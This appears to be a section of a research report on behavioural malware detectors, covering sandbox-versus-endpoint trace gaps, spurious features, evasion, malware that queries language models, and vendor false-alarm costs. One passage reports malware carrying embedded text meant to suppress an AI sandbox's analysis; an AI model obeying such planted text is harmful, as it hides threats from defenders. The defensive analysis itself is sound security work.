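There is separate evidence that the environments themselves matter. On the public leaderboard that Kaya, Chen and colleagues maintain, the model trained on endpoint traces catches 49.5% of malware on endpoints, but only 9.0% on Tencent's sandbox traces and 20.9% on VirusTotal's. If harder endpoint samples explained the whole gap, this model should do better on the easier sandbox samples, but it does much worse. It trained on so little malware that it has never seen most of the sandbox families, which explains part of the drop. However, sandbox-trained models also fail on endpoint traces, despite having seen tens of thousands of samples.

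### How far endpoint traces lie from the training data

The table gives the average normalised compression distance between sandbox and endpoint traces for three malware families and two benign publishers. A higher value means the traces are less similar. Emotet is a banking trojan and Khalesi steals information.

| | Within Tencent sandbox | Within VirusTotal sandbox | Between endpoints | Tencent to endpoints | VirusTotal to endpoints |
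|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wannacry | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Emotet | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Khalesi | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Opera | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Roblox | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Wannacry's traces from the Tencent sandbox are much further from its endpoint traces (0.67) than the endpoint traces are from each other (0.44), so something about the sandbox makes them unlike traces from any ordinary computer. Opera's Tencent traces are about as far from its endpoint traces as those are from each other, so the sandbox resembles a single additional endpoint. Emotet varies nearly as much in Tencent's sandbox as on endpoints, although programs generally vary little in a sandbox.

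Training on data from both sandboxes hardly helped, and the best true positive rate on endpoints was 17.5%. The average distance between the sandboxes was 0.28 for Wannacry and between 0.38 and 0.55 for the others. In most cases, this was well below the distance from either sandbox to the endpoints.

Endpoint malware traces tend to receive lower scores the further they are from the same family's Tencent sandbox traces. Kaya and colleagues sorted the endpoint traces into groups of 30 by their average distance from the Tencent traces. Emotet traces at a distance of 0.60 received an average score of about 0.90 from the Tencent-trained model, and those at 0.75 received about 0.60. One would expect this if the model recognises malware by its resemblance to sandbox runs. But an infection that fails early would also produce an unusual trace with less evidence of malicious behaviour, so the pattern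 doesn't prove that unfamiliarity alone lowers the score.

### When one program gets many scores

To see how behaviour variability affects a single file, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for all its endpoint traces from the first 24 hours. With the endpoint-trained model, this averaged 9.9 percentage points for malware and 5.6 for benign samples. Scores from the sandbox-trained model varied more. Some malware samples scored almost the same everywhere, while some varied more than twice as much as the average. Botnet malware, which carries out whatever commands its operators send, was among the more variable kinds.

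An invented example shows what a spread of this size can do. Suppose that one piece of malware has scores that follow a normal distribution across machines, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the product flags any score of 0.65 or more. The share of machines on which the product misses it is

$$P(f(x) < 0.65) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.65-0.70}{0.10}\right) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31,$$

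where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The file and the detector are the same everywhere, yet the malware goes undetected on about 31% of machines. If the mean score were 0.95 with the same spread, the product would miss the malware on only about 0.1% of machines. If the mean were 0.60, the product would miss it on most machines but catch it on 31%.

The spread in scores matters mainly for programs that score near the threshold. On some computers, the detector misses malware that it would otherwise always catch, and on a few it catches malware that it would otherwise always miss. These effects can cancel out in the average TPR, but each user's protection still depends on chance.

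Variation in benign scores can also cause missed malware, though less obviously. If a few runs of harmless programs score unusually high, the vendor has to raise the threshold to keep the FPR at 1%, and more malware then falls below it. This seems to explain little of the gap, however. When Kaya and colleagues trained the model to ignore differences between runs of the same sample, the average deviation for benign samples fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the TPR rose by only about one point.

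Real scores need not form a bell curve. The endpoint-trained model gave RobloxLauncher, a game launcher, an average score of 0.26 when it downloaded images and sounds and 0.38 when it apparently started the game. Both exceed the benign average of about 0.13, probably partly because some Roblox programs were wrongly labelled as malware in the training data, but this cannot explain the difference between two kinds of run from the same file. With a threshold between the two averages, the product would tend to raise an alarm when the user starts the game but not when the game updates.

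Neither sandbox started the game. In VirusTotal's sandbox the launcher downloaded its files, and in Tencent's it wrote a log and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. Ponte and colleagues point out that analysts may need several runs to reach the different paths through a program, but often lack the time. For RobloxLauncher, a longer run would not have helped unless a person, or software imitating one, had clicked the right item. A detector trained on sandbox runs would therefore first encounter an ordinary use of the program on a customer's computer.

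Sandbox traces can be good enough for a program like OperaPatcher, which needs no user input. It creates nearly the same language and library files in both sandboxes as it does on endpoints, so its scores are stable.

The Wannacry ransomware tests how models score an attack that leaves little evidence. The endpoint-trained model gave an average score of 0.97 to endpoint traces with at least one published sign of compromise and 0.52 to those without. Even 0.52 is four times the benign average, so the model had learned something beyond the published signs, but a detector with a strict threshold could miss these traces. Very few endpoint traces lacked all the published signs, so 0.52 is a rough estimate. The model trained on Tencent sandbox traces scored the two groups almost alike, at 0.82 and 0.78, so it was apparently relying mostly on other features. Some of the features that sandbox-trained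 models rely on have nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

### Features that exist in only one sandbox

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not once the detector is in use. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 file names that appeared often in one sandbox, only in malware traces, and rarely or never anywhere else. One of these names, "Spotify", appeared in the traces of 3.0% of samples in VirusTotal's training data (about 1,300 programs, all malware) and 0.2% of samples in the endpoint training data (a few dozen programs, all benign).

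The malware labels behind this association were correct. Some malware, known as file infectors, attaches its code to other programs on the machine. The researchers believe that the sandbox's operators had installed Spotify and the programming language Python to make the machine resemble an American user's computer, and that the infectors attacked both. Tencent's sandbox appears to have contained SogouExplorer, a Chinese web browser, for a similar reason. Its name appeared for 9.0% of the Tencent samples, again only for malware.

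Tencent's traces also contained the name of a program that a Chinese bank gives its customers. The program attracted trojans that steal banking data. Installing such a program is good practice for an analyst who wants to provoke malware into revealing itself, but a model trained on the resulting traces learns the program's name as a feature.

On a user's computer, the same infector would attack whatever programs it found. Its trace would still include the malicious act of modifying other programs, but usually not the name the model had learned, so the model could miss it. The same spurious feature would raise the score of a harmless program that touched Spotify's files, which could cause a false alarm.

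Such features also make it harder for a model to learn better ones. In a simple detector that multiplies each feature $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$, adds the results and converts the sum into a score $f(x)$, the usual training method changes each weight in proportion to

$$(y - f(x))\,x_k,$$

where $y$ is 1 for malware and 0 for benign samples. Early in training, an infector's trace might score 0.5, and every feature in it gets a sizeable correction. Once the name "Spotify" alone is enough to raise the score to 0.99, the factor $y - f(x)$ has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01. The weights for the infector's other actions then receive only a fiftieth of the correction, even though those actions would have been more useful on a real machine. The networks in the study are more complicated, but the same effect occurs in them.

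Kaya and colleagues did not measure how much malware these names cause a detector to miss. The names have limited reach, since SogouExplorer, the most common of the four described in detail, appears in about 12% of the Tencent malware, and most of the hundred or so names occur together in the same traces. They probably explain part of the drop and are the clearest example of a wider tendency to fit the sandbox. There may be many weaker features of the same kind that no one would notice in a list of file names.

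### When a short trace counts as evidence of malware

Sandbox evasion creates another misleading pattern. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40–80% of malware uses at least one technique to avoid analysis. Such malware often leaves only a short trace in a sandbox. Most of the shortest Tencent traces came from malware, and the model learned to give short traces high scores. On endpoints, short traces were no more likely than others to come from malware, but the model still scored them highly.

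About a fifth of endpoint traces contain fewer than ten actions. A version of the sandbox-trained model with a more realistic mix of malware in its training data had a TPR of 15% on these short traces, compared with 20% on all traces. The TPR is probably lower on short traces because the model gives high scores to benign ones as well as malicious ones, so the threshold must rise to keep false alarms at 1%.

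To connect this pattern with evasion, the researchers examined the 30 malware families in both the endpoint and Tencent test sets. They treated a family as probably evasive if it made fewer registry changes in the sandbox than on endpoints, and nine families met this criterion. In the sandbox, the Tencent-trained model did better on these nine families than on the other 21, with a TPR of 89.8% against 83.0%. On endpoints, it did slightly worse on the nine, with 20.4% against 23.3%.

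The sandbox comparison is the stronger evidence, because each group contained about 2,900 samples. The endpoint comparison had only 49 samples from the evasive families, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to one or two programs. The method also cannot distinguish a family that detected the sandbox from one that failed because it had no network connection. Running time is a less likely explanation for the differences in trace length, because 82% of the endpoint traces came from runs of under 90 seconds, about as long as a sandbox run.

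Saul and colleagues found a different problem with short traces when they tested the detection rules that their language model had written. In all seven sandboxes that supplied their data, the malware that the rules missed had much shorter behaviour reports than the malware they caught. Some of these programs had probably evaded analysis and others had crashed. A model that learned to treat short traces as a sign of malware would have caught many of them and scored better on a sandbox test, but it would produce false alarms on endpoints, because many harmless programs also do very little in a given run.

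### Tests since 2018

The endpoint traces are more than eight years old, and much of the malware in them has disappeared. Kaya and colleagues argue that their findings still apply because they concern the difference between sandboxes and users' machines, not the threats of one year. That difference still exists. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) compared seven sandboxes with three reference computers. Older methods of recognising a virtual machine could no longer distinguish the two groups, but twelve signs of installed software were present on the reference computers and absent from all seven sandboxes. The study did not test detectors, so it does not show whether the loss in TPR would be larger or smaller today.

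Research on detectors still relies mainly on sandboxes. Saul and colleagues retrained Neurlux on behaviour reports for samples from 2019 and tested it on samples from 2020, where it had a TPR of 92.5% at an FPR of about 1%. Kaya and colleagues measured a TPR close to this for the same design in sandbox tests, but about 10% on endpoint traces.

Some newer work uses several machines, but without ordinary users. *Whetstones* (2026) describes a behavioural defence that kept its FPR at or below 0.66% on seven virtual machines with three kinds of workload. Scripts generated the activity, and the paper acknowledges that real users behave more diversely.

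Repeating the 2018 comparison would require a vendor to share new endpoint traces or to test outside researchers' models on them itself. Kaya and colleagues offer such a test on the old traces through their leaderboard, where anyone can submit a trained detector. In January 2026 the leaderboard listed six models, all from Kaya and colleagues.

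## What attackers can exploit

Attackers can exploit variable program behaviour both when a detector is trained and when it is used. Malware that does nothing harmful in a sandbox produces misleading training data. If its behaviour depends on the machine or on a remote server, it may do something on a user's computer that no recorded trace contains. An attacker can also add harmless actions to lower the malware's detection score, or produce a trace too large for the analysis system to process.

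### Withholding behaviour from the sandbox

Sandbox evasion requires no knowledge of the detector. The malware only has to distinguish an analyst's machine from a victim's, then stop or do something harmless on the analyst's machine. Research papers and public code collections document many checks for telling the two apart, and malware authors often copy existing ones.

This mainly harms detectors trained in sandboxes. Their training data include traces labelled as malware that contain little malicious behaviour, so a model can learn to treat short traces as suspicious. Training on endpoint traces avoids most of this problem, because malware normally carries out its malicious actions on a victim's computer. But endpoint traces still need labels, and if the antivirus engines that supply them relied on sandbox runs, an evasive sample could enter the training data as benign.

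An estimated 40–80% of malware uses at least one evasive technique, a figure Kaya and colleagues attribute to *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022). That study analysed 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and found that the prevalence of evasive malware rose by only 12% over the decade, though the techniques changed considerably. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs, including a benign control group, and found at least one evasive technique in about 30% of malware from 2016 and more than 40% of malware from 2020.

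Earlier estimates, which Maffia and colleagues also collected, disagree wildly.

| Year | What the study counted | Share of malware |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Less malicious behaviour under a debugger or in a virtual machine | 40% |
| 2009 | Techniques aimed at one particular sandbox | 0.03% |
| 2011 | Attempts to evade that same sandbox | 25.6% |
| 2012 | Checks for virtual machines | 81.4% |
| 2012–14 | Checks for one brand of virtual machine | 20% |
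| 2017 | Checks for one kind of monitoring software | 15.6% |

Maffia and colleagues blame small datasets and unclear methods for the variation in the figures. A small dataset cannot explain the lowest figure, which comes from a 2009 study of 901,294 samples. Differences in what each study counted probably matter more. Another 12.45% of the 2009 samples ended without doing much, and some of those may also have been evasive.

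Most of these figures count programs that contain a check, whether or not it succeeded in hiding their behaviour. Maffia and colleagues' tool recognises 53 documented techniques and gives false answers to those that would expose it, so the program keeps running. A sandbox with similar defences could record a full trace from evasive malware. But a count of documented techniques misses any new ones.

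These checks are also weak evidence of malice. Four of the supposed anti-analysis techniques were common in benign software, which may, for example, count a machine's processors to decide how to divide its work. A detector that treated such checks as a sign of malware would raise false alarms.

Evasion can also lose attackers real victims, because many companies now run their servers on virtual machines and malware that avoids virtual machines won't run there. Maffia and colleagues think this explains why checks for virtual machines became less common. They found these checks in about 20% of recent samples, and checks for a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, in 80%. (The 80% is well above their overall figure for 2020, so these shares may refer only to evasive samples.) *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* argues that, instead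 of checking for virtual machines, malware increasingly checks what software a machine runs, and AI tools are a recent example of software that sandboxes lack.

Attackers can also exploit language models that read sandbox results. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Cisco Talos, a security research group, found malware containing text meant to suppress an AI sandbox's analysis. One such text, which the group traced to a security instructor, appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

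### Behaviour that depends on the machine, the date or the operator

Malware can leave an unrepresentative trace even if it doesn't recognise a sandbox. The Ramnit worm's long traces depend on a flaw in Windows 7, and Kuaizip stopped installing programs when its downloads failed. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that for at least half of the malware samples in the 2018 collection, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines.

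An attacker can write such malware without knowing anything about the detector, or even intending the variation. Remote commands give an attacker more control, because whoever runs the server can decide what each copy does and when, and can change this after a vendor has recorded the sample and trained a model on it. These cases come from real machines, so the variation does occur in the field, but nobody knows how often attackers use it to avoid detection. An operator may, for example, send two victims different commands only because their computers contain different things worth stealing.

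This kind of variation affects both sandbox-trained and endpoint-trained detectors. Endpoint training exposes a model to more environments, but not to commands that the operator has not yet sent.

Differences between machines also give an attacker repeated chances. Take the invented malware from the previous section, which the product misses on 31% of machines. If it reaches ten machines and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one copy goes undetected is

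$$1-(1-0.31)^{10} \approx 0.98.$$

An intruder may need only one compromised machine, but the defender also gets repeated chances. If misses are independent, the probability that the product misses all ten copies is $0.31^{10}$, or less than one in 100,000, and a single detection lets the vendor block the file everywhere. Within one company, misses would not be independent, because its computers tend to have similar software and settings. The product would therefore be more likely than this calculation suggests to miss every copy, and also more likely to catch every copy.

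High variability can even reveal malware. Avllazagaj and colleagues suggest that a detector with access to runs from many machines could treat large differences in file creation as a sign of malware. This would not help detectors that judge each trace separately, such as those Kaya and colleagues tested.

### Malware that queries a language model

Some recent malware queries a language model while it runs. This could make its behaviour more variable, because the next step no longer has to come from the file or a human operator. Google reported the first such families in November 2025 and called the practice "still nascent". The two best-known examples, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, use the model for different purposes.

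PROMPTFLUX, which appears to be experimental, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code every hour, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Larsen, a member of the Google team, describes it in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* as attempting to modify itself. Rewriting the code changes the file's hash and may defeat signatures, but if the new version does the same things, its trace should look much the same. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) describes both families as changing their behaviour mid-attack, but the reported change in PROMPTFLUX is mainly to its code, which makes it a greater problem for static checks than for behavioural detectors.

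APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator while querying a model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for Windows commands. These commands collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes Google as saying that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, had reported the same malware in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG.

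PROMPTSTEAL uses a language model to generate its commands, so two runs of the same file could contain different commands. Their effects may still be similar, because copying a folder of documents creates similar files however the command is worded. There appears to be no published set of traces from repeated runs that would show how much they vary.

SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google described more malware families that request source code for particular tasks from Gemini while running. The malware's behaviour could change as well as its code, depending on how much Gemini's answers differ between runs.

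A more ambitious design, CLOSEDQUORUM, followed in September. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as a Windows program meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program asks up to four commercial models to vote on its next action and carries out the winning choice, so it needs no further commands from a person. The models choose from a fixed menu that includes stealing data, injecting code into another program and making sure the malware survives a restart.

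CLOSEDQUORUM's behaviour can therefore vary while its code stays the same, but each choice can only run a function already in the file. The models' votes determine which functions run and in what order. A detector that counts pairs of tokens within each action would be unaffected by the order, though it could still miss a run containing only the less suspicious actions. Detectors that use the sequence of the whole trace, such as Neurlux and Nebula, could be affected by both the choice of actions and their order.

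Cisco Talos has not confirmed any use of CLOSEDQUORUM against victims. The copy it examined had placeholders instead of model credentials, so the researchers worked out how the voting works from the code and never observed a complete run. But they linked the developer to posts on criminal forums dating back to 2025, so CLOSEDQUORUM is unlikely to be a purely academic experiment.

An attacker who uses such malware needs working accounts with model providers but does not need to know anything about the detector. Relying on these accounts is a weakness. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* lists refusals, usage limits, malformed answers and account closures as things that could slow or stop an attack. A sandbox without an internet connection would probably record little, because the malware could not reach the models. A detector trained on sandbox records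 could then learn as little from this malware as from a deliberately evasive sample.

Querying a model also leaves evidence. Cisco Talos advises defenders to look for combinations of signs, such as an unfamiliar program that contacts several AI providers within a short time and injects code into other processes. The contacts are network events, which the 2018 traces don't include, so the detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested could not have used them. Static checks may also find evidence. Help Net Security describes a Talos tool that searches file metadata for embedded prompts and the addresses of model providers, without running the program.

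### Adding actions to change the score

An attacker can also try to lower the score a model gives a piece of malware by making the malware perform extra, harmless actions. Removing actions is harder because the malware may need them to work. Adding actions that lower the score takes more knowledge than evading a sandbox. The attacker needs access to the model, or to a substitute that responds similarly, and must be able to alter the program. The evidence so far comes from laboratories. In principle, the technique threatens detectors trained on either sandbox or endpoint data, although some designs limit what added actions can achieve.

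Behaviour variability makes this attack less reliable, because additions that produce a benign verdict on one recorded trace may fail when the program behaves differently on its next run. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack deceived detectors in 99% of cases on recorded traces, but in roughly 57% to 99% of cases when the altered programs ran again, depending on the setting. The new runs took place in a sandbox, where programs usually vary less than on users' computers, so the attack might be less reliable there.

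A calculation shows why success on a recorded trace can mislead. Suppose that an altered program scores 0.60 on the recorded trace and the detector's threshold is 0.65. If its scores on other machines follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the share of machines on which the product still flags it is

$$P(f(x) \ge 0.65) = 1-\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.31.$$

The true share could well be higher. If the additions suit the recorded run better than other runs, the average score on those other runs will be above 0.60. A vendor that tests its detector only on stored, altered traces may therefore overestimate how often the attack would succeed. But the attack succeeded 99% of the time in the most favourable setting, so a vendor cannot rely on variability for protection.

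### Traces too large to process

Behavioural data can also overwhelm the system that collects it. Gkritsis, Patsakis and Stergiopoulos (2026) tested 18 analysis and endpoint products in *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization*, and seven failed to process the data properly. Some produced incomplete reports or none. In some cases the malicious action ran normally but the analyst did not see it.

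This attack requires no knowledge of the detection model and no special rights on the machine. It is known only from laboratory tests, and several vendors have since issued fixes or changed their settings. Endpoint products designed to block threats immediately, including Microsoft Defender, stopped the test program before it could cause the problem. Gkritsis and colleagues note that this does not show those products could have handled the data.

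The weakness mainly affects sandboxes and tools that record activity for later review. Exploiting it could remove malicious behaviour from a sandbox-trained detector's training traces or leave a sample with no trace. The same could happen to an endpoint-trained detector if its data comes from such a tool. In either case, the attacker succeeds if the vendor treats a failed or incomplete analysis as a benign result.

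### When no attack on the model is needed

Kaya and colleagues did not test attacks on their models because they wanted to measure how ordinary conditions affect detection. The malware dates from 2018, before they trained the models, so nobody had adapted it to evade those models. Even so, the best endpoint-trained design missed about half of it, and the same design trained on Tencent's sandbox traces missed about 83%. Not all of these misses come from behaviour variability, but attackers benefit from them without studying the model.

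These rates limit how much an attacker can gain by deceiving the model. Without an attack, a share $1-\mathrm{TPR}$ of malware gets through. An attack that always worked would let all of it through, so it would multiply the amount of undetected malware by

$$\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}.$$

Evading a detector that really caught 95% of malware would multiply the amount that goes undetected by 20. The factor is about 2 for the endpoint-trained detector and only 1.2 for the sandbox-trained one. These are averages, and a malware author whose own malware is always caught has more to gain. For many others, releasing the malware unchanged and accepting some detections may make more sense than working out how to deceive the model. That would change if vendors became much better at detecting ordinary malware on endpoints, because attackers would then gain more by deceiving the model.

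## Operational risks for security vendors

The behavioural detector is the last automatic check in the pipeline, so nothing later corrects its mistakes. If it misses malware, an infection that has already begun will continue. If it raises a false alarm, the product may quarantine a program the customer was using.

A vendor that misses malware may identify it later by other means, and Avllazagaj and colleagues note that updates then clean the infected machines. But most of the damage comes early. Kaya and colleagues found that, for an average malware sample in the 2018 endpoint collection, 67% of the recorded runs took place within 24 hours of the first, so a vendor that needs a day to investigate such a sample is too late to prevent about two thirds of its runs.

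According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), which accompanies a regular test of antivirus products, a false alarm reported by a single customer can cause a great deal of engineering and support work, and sometimes data loss or downtime.

### How the errors add up

Avllazagaj and colleagues classed 2,424 of their 26,488 samples, or 9.15%, as malware. If a vendor's earlier checks leave 10,000 samples undecided and the same share of them is malware, the detector must classify 915 malicious samples and 9,085 others. An FPR of 1% then produces about 91 false alarms. The endpoint-trained detector, with a TPR of 49.5%, catches 453 malicious samples and misses 462. The sandbox-trained detector, with a TPR of 16.7%, catches only 153 for the same number of false alarms.

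The 9.15% share is based on the 2019 labels and falls to about 3.5% with Kaya and colleagues' later labels. It would be far lower, perhaps 0.1%, for a product that scores every program a customer runs, not only the undecided ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 samples in each case.

| Share of malware | TPR | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
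| 9.15% | 49.5% | 453 | 462 | 91 | 83% |
| 9.15% | 16.7% | 153 | 762 | 91 | 63% |
| 3.5% | 49.5% | 173 | 177 | 97 | 64% |
| 3.5% | 16.7% | 58 | 292 | 97 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 49.5% | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 16.7% | 2 | 8 | 100 | 2% |

If $\pi$ is the share of malware, false alarms outnumber detections whenever

$$\pi < \frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

At an FPR of 1%, false alarms outnumber correct ones when malware makes up less than about 2.0% of the data for the endpoint-trained detector, and less than about 5.6% for the sandbox-trained one. The two estimates of the malware share in the 2018 data, 9.15% and 3.5%, fall on either side of 5.6%, so whether the sandbox-trained detector would have raised more false alarms than correct ones depends on whose labels one accepts.

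More false alarms than detections can still be a good bargain if infections are costly enough. Let $C_I$ be the damage that the vendor prevents by stopping an infection and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Running the detector is worthwhile if

$$\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} \cdot C_I > (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR} \cdot C_F.$$

With 9.15% malware, the endpoint-trained detector passes this test if stopping an infection is worth more than a fifth of the cost of a false alarm. With 0.1% malware, stopping an infection has to be worth about 20 times the cost of a false alarm. That value is plausible for ransomware on a company network but doubtful for a program that only shows advertisements.

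### Different verdicts for different customers

These calculations count each sample once, but a vendor's customers run the same file on many machines, and the detector judges each run separately.

Take 9,085 benign programs that each run on 50 machines. An FPR of 1% produces about 4,500 false alarms among these runs, but they could be distributed in very different ways. If the detector always flags the same programs, 91 programs fail on every machine. If every run has the same independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the share of programs that at least one customer sees flagged is

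$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

or nearly 3,600 programs, most of them on a single machine. Real detectors must fall somewhere in between, since some benign programs score high everywhere and others only on certain runs. The more the behaviour of benign programs varies, the more programs a given FPR affects.

False alarms that occur on only a few machines may be harder to deal with than those that occur on every machine. If a detector flags a harmless program everywhere, the vendor receives many similar complaints and can reproduce the error by running the file. If it flags the program on only one machine in 50, an analyst who runs the file in the laboratory will probably get a different trace and a harmless score. The analyst therefore needs the customer's trace as well as the file.

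Malware detections are difficult to appeal even when they don't depend on a program's behaviour. In November 2026 a developer using the name VectorRoute asked on a Microsoft forum for an *Official route to request Defender detection review*. Defender had quarantined two new builds of a Windows application before they ran, though it had passed the preceding build under the same version of its definitions. Microsoft's submission portal required a sample file, and the files were in quarantine. The developer accepted that the detections might be correct. Reviewing a submitted file works less well for behavioural detections than for static ones, because the program may not repeat the suspicious behaviour.

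A vendor must also rule out other reasons for inconsistent verdicts. AV-Comparatives notes that products can raise more false alarms offline, when they can't consult an allowlist in the cloud. In its March 2026 test, F-Secure and TotalAV each had 19 false alarms and Fortect had 10, though all three use the Avira engine. AV-Comparatives attributes such differences to settings, allowlists, additional engines and delays in passing on updates.

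When verdicts on the same malware differ across machines, the vendor could pool them so that one detection protects every customer who has not yet run the file. Customers who have already run it would still have to clean up their machines.

### Benign programs that look like malware

Some false alarms are largely systematic. Kaya and colleagues' endpoint-trained model gave the Windows Defender patches in the endpoint test set (files whose names begin with "AM_Delta") an average score of 0.37, more than twice the average for benign samples. A randomly chosen malware sample scored higher than one of these patches only 62.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for benign samples in general.

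These patches also cause missed malware. The 8,100 benign test samples included about 620 of them, and an FPR of 1% allows only 81 false alarms. Even if every false alarm were a patch, the detector could flag only about one patch in eight. The threshold must therefore be higher than most patches' scores, and any malware with similar scores goes undetected. A sandbox test would not have revealed the problem, because the sandbox test set contained only two such files.

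Vendors can use an allowlist to exempt Microsoft Defender patches. Kaya and colleagues found that a popular configuration for Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, already exempts them by name. Checking the publisher's digital signature would be safer because names are easy to imitate, but signed programs can also be malicious. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that someone stole codes from DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, and used them to obtain 60 certificates for signing software. Some of these were then used to sign malware. A vendor can reasonably trust Microsoft's signature on a Defender patch, but it cannot clear every program just because it is signed.

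Roblox shows how wrong labels create false alarms. The endpoint-trained model had learned from 19 Roblox samples, six of them labelled as malware, and it gave traces from the benign Roblox test samples an average score of 0.40. If the model could tell only that a trace came from Roblox, it would minimise the usual training loss,

$$-6\log p - 13\log(1-p),$$

by giving every Roblox trace a score of $p = 6/19 \approx 0.32$. Kaya and colleagues also repeated malware samples during training to balance the classes, which would push this score higher. The labels alone could therefore account for much of the 0.40. Graded labels, which reflect how many engines flagged a file, are one way to soften this effect.

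Vendors may also be copying each other's mistakes. AV-Comparatives says that some vendors increasingly defend a false alarm by pointing out that other products flag the same file on a multi-scanning service. In March 2026, 15 of the 20 products it tested flagged some part of a clean package called Thinkgrinder. Some of these products share an engine, but together the 15 use eight different engines. If all eight flagged the same file, and did so on VirusTotal too, the rule of more than five detections would label that file as malware. A detector trained on that label would then learn its competitors' error.

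### What one run per program hides

Vendors also use traces to sort malware into families, and often combine the behaviour of a family's samples to write detection rules. Avllazagaj and colleagues tested how well this works when one sample can behave in several ways. They took four traces of each of the 2,424 malware samples, recorded in the same week on different machines, and grouped the 9,696 traces with a published clustering method that uses normalised compression distance. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with new random traces and analysed the run with the median number of clusters, which was 93.

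On average, the four traces of a sample fell into one cluster for 67% of samples, two for 27%, three for 5% and four for 1%. When they fell into two clusters, they split three to one or two to two, which separates half or two thirds of the possible pairs. Across all samples, including those with three or four clusters, two runs of the same sample would fall into different clusters between 19% and 23% of the time. So if a vendor has only one trace per sample, running the sample on another machine would change its cluster about one time in five.

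Most of the samples had no known family name, so the experiment cannot show which cluster was correct, but it does show that clusters of single traces partly reflect the machines on which the samples ran. A vendor could write two sets of rules for one piece of malware, or base a family's rules on traces that omit much of its members' behaviour.

Benign software raises a similar problem for anomaly detection, which learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Vendors using this method don't have to anticipate what malware will do, but they need a good record of what harmless programs do. Avllazagaj and colleagues tested AccessMiner, an anomaly detector other researchers designed in 2010, on the file writes in the 2018 traces. When they trained it on one random run of each benign program, it flagged most of the other runs as anomalies. Training on all the available benign runs improved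 the results, though detection rates stayed below those in the original AccessMiner study.

The original study used popular benign programs, while the 2018 collection consists mostly of less popular ones, whose behaviour may be closer to that of malware. Avllazagaj and colleagues conclude that the training data must include rare programs. This is difficult for vendors, because they have the fewest traces of these programs. AV-Comparatives also argues against dismissing false alarms on rare files, because the faulty rule that caused one may later flag a widely used file.

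### False-alarm incidents in 2026

The best-documented incidents of 2026 came from other parts of security products. Around the start of May, a Defender update quarantined two DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which websites and signed programs to trust. Defender labelled them a severe trojan, and iTnews reports that some users thought their systems were infected. A later update restored the certificates. In September, WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reported that Safe Links, Defender's filter for web links, had marked ordinary Google links as malware because of a classification error.

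Neither incident involved a program's behaviour. A faulty update affects many machines at once, so customers notice it quickly and the vendor can reverse it with another update. False alarms caused by behaviour variability would be scattered over many programs and customers, and few would make the news. The lack of public incidents is therefore weak evidence that such false alarms are rare.

Product tests give some evidence that false alarms occur at the last stage. AV-Comparatives scans and runs a set of clean files and lists what each product flagged. It labels a false alarm "Blocked" if the product stopped the file during or after execution, or gave no clear name for the threat. Nine of Quick Heal's 16 false alarms in March 2026 and five of Avast's nine had this label. Some of these are probably behavioural, but the list doesn't show how many.

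In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), false alarms ranged from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda and affected the results that vendors can advertise. F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate, missing only two of 10,000 malware samples, but their 19 false alarms kept them from receiving the top award. Microsoft received it with seven missed samples and three false alarms. A vendor that lowered its detection threshold to catch a few more samples could easily end up with a worse rating.

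### Why products can still score above 99%

All 20 products in the March 2026 test protected against more than 99% of the malware. This seems hard to reconcile with a behavioural detector that misses half of what it sees. But the test measures the whole pipeline. If the static stages catch a share $s$ of all malware and the behavioural stage catches a share $d$ of the rest, the total is

$$T = s + (1-s)d.$$

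In an example from Kaya and colleagues, static stages catch 95% of malware and a behavioural stage catches 80% of the remainder, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural stage caught only 50% of the remainder, the total would fall to 97.5%, and at 17% it would fall to about 95.9%. The highest and lowest totals differ by only about three percentage points, but the share of malware that gets through rises from 1% to about 4.1%, so customers would suffer about four times as many infections with the weakest detector as with the strongest.

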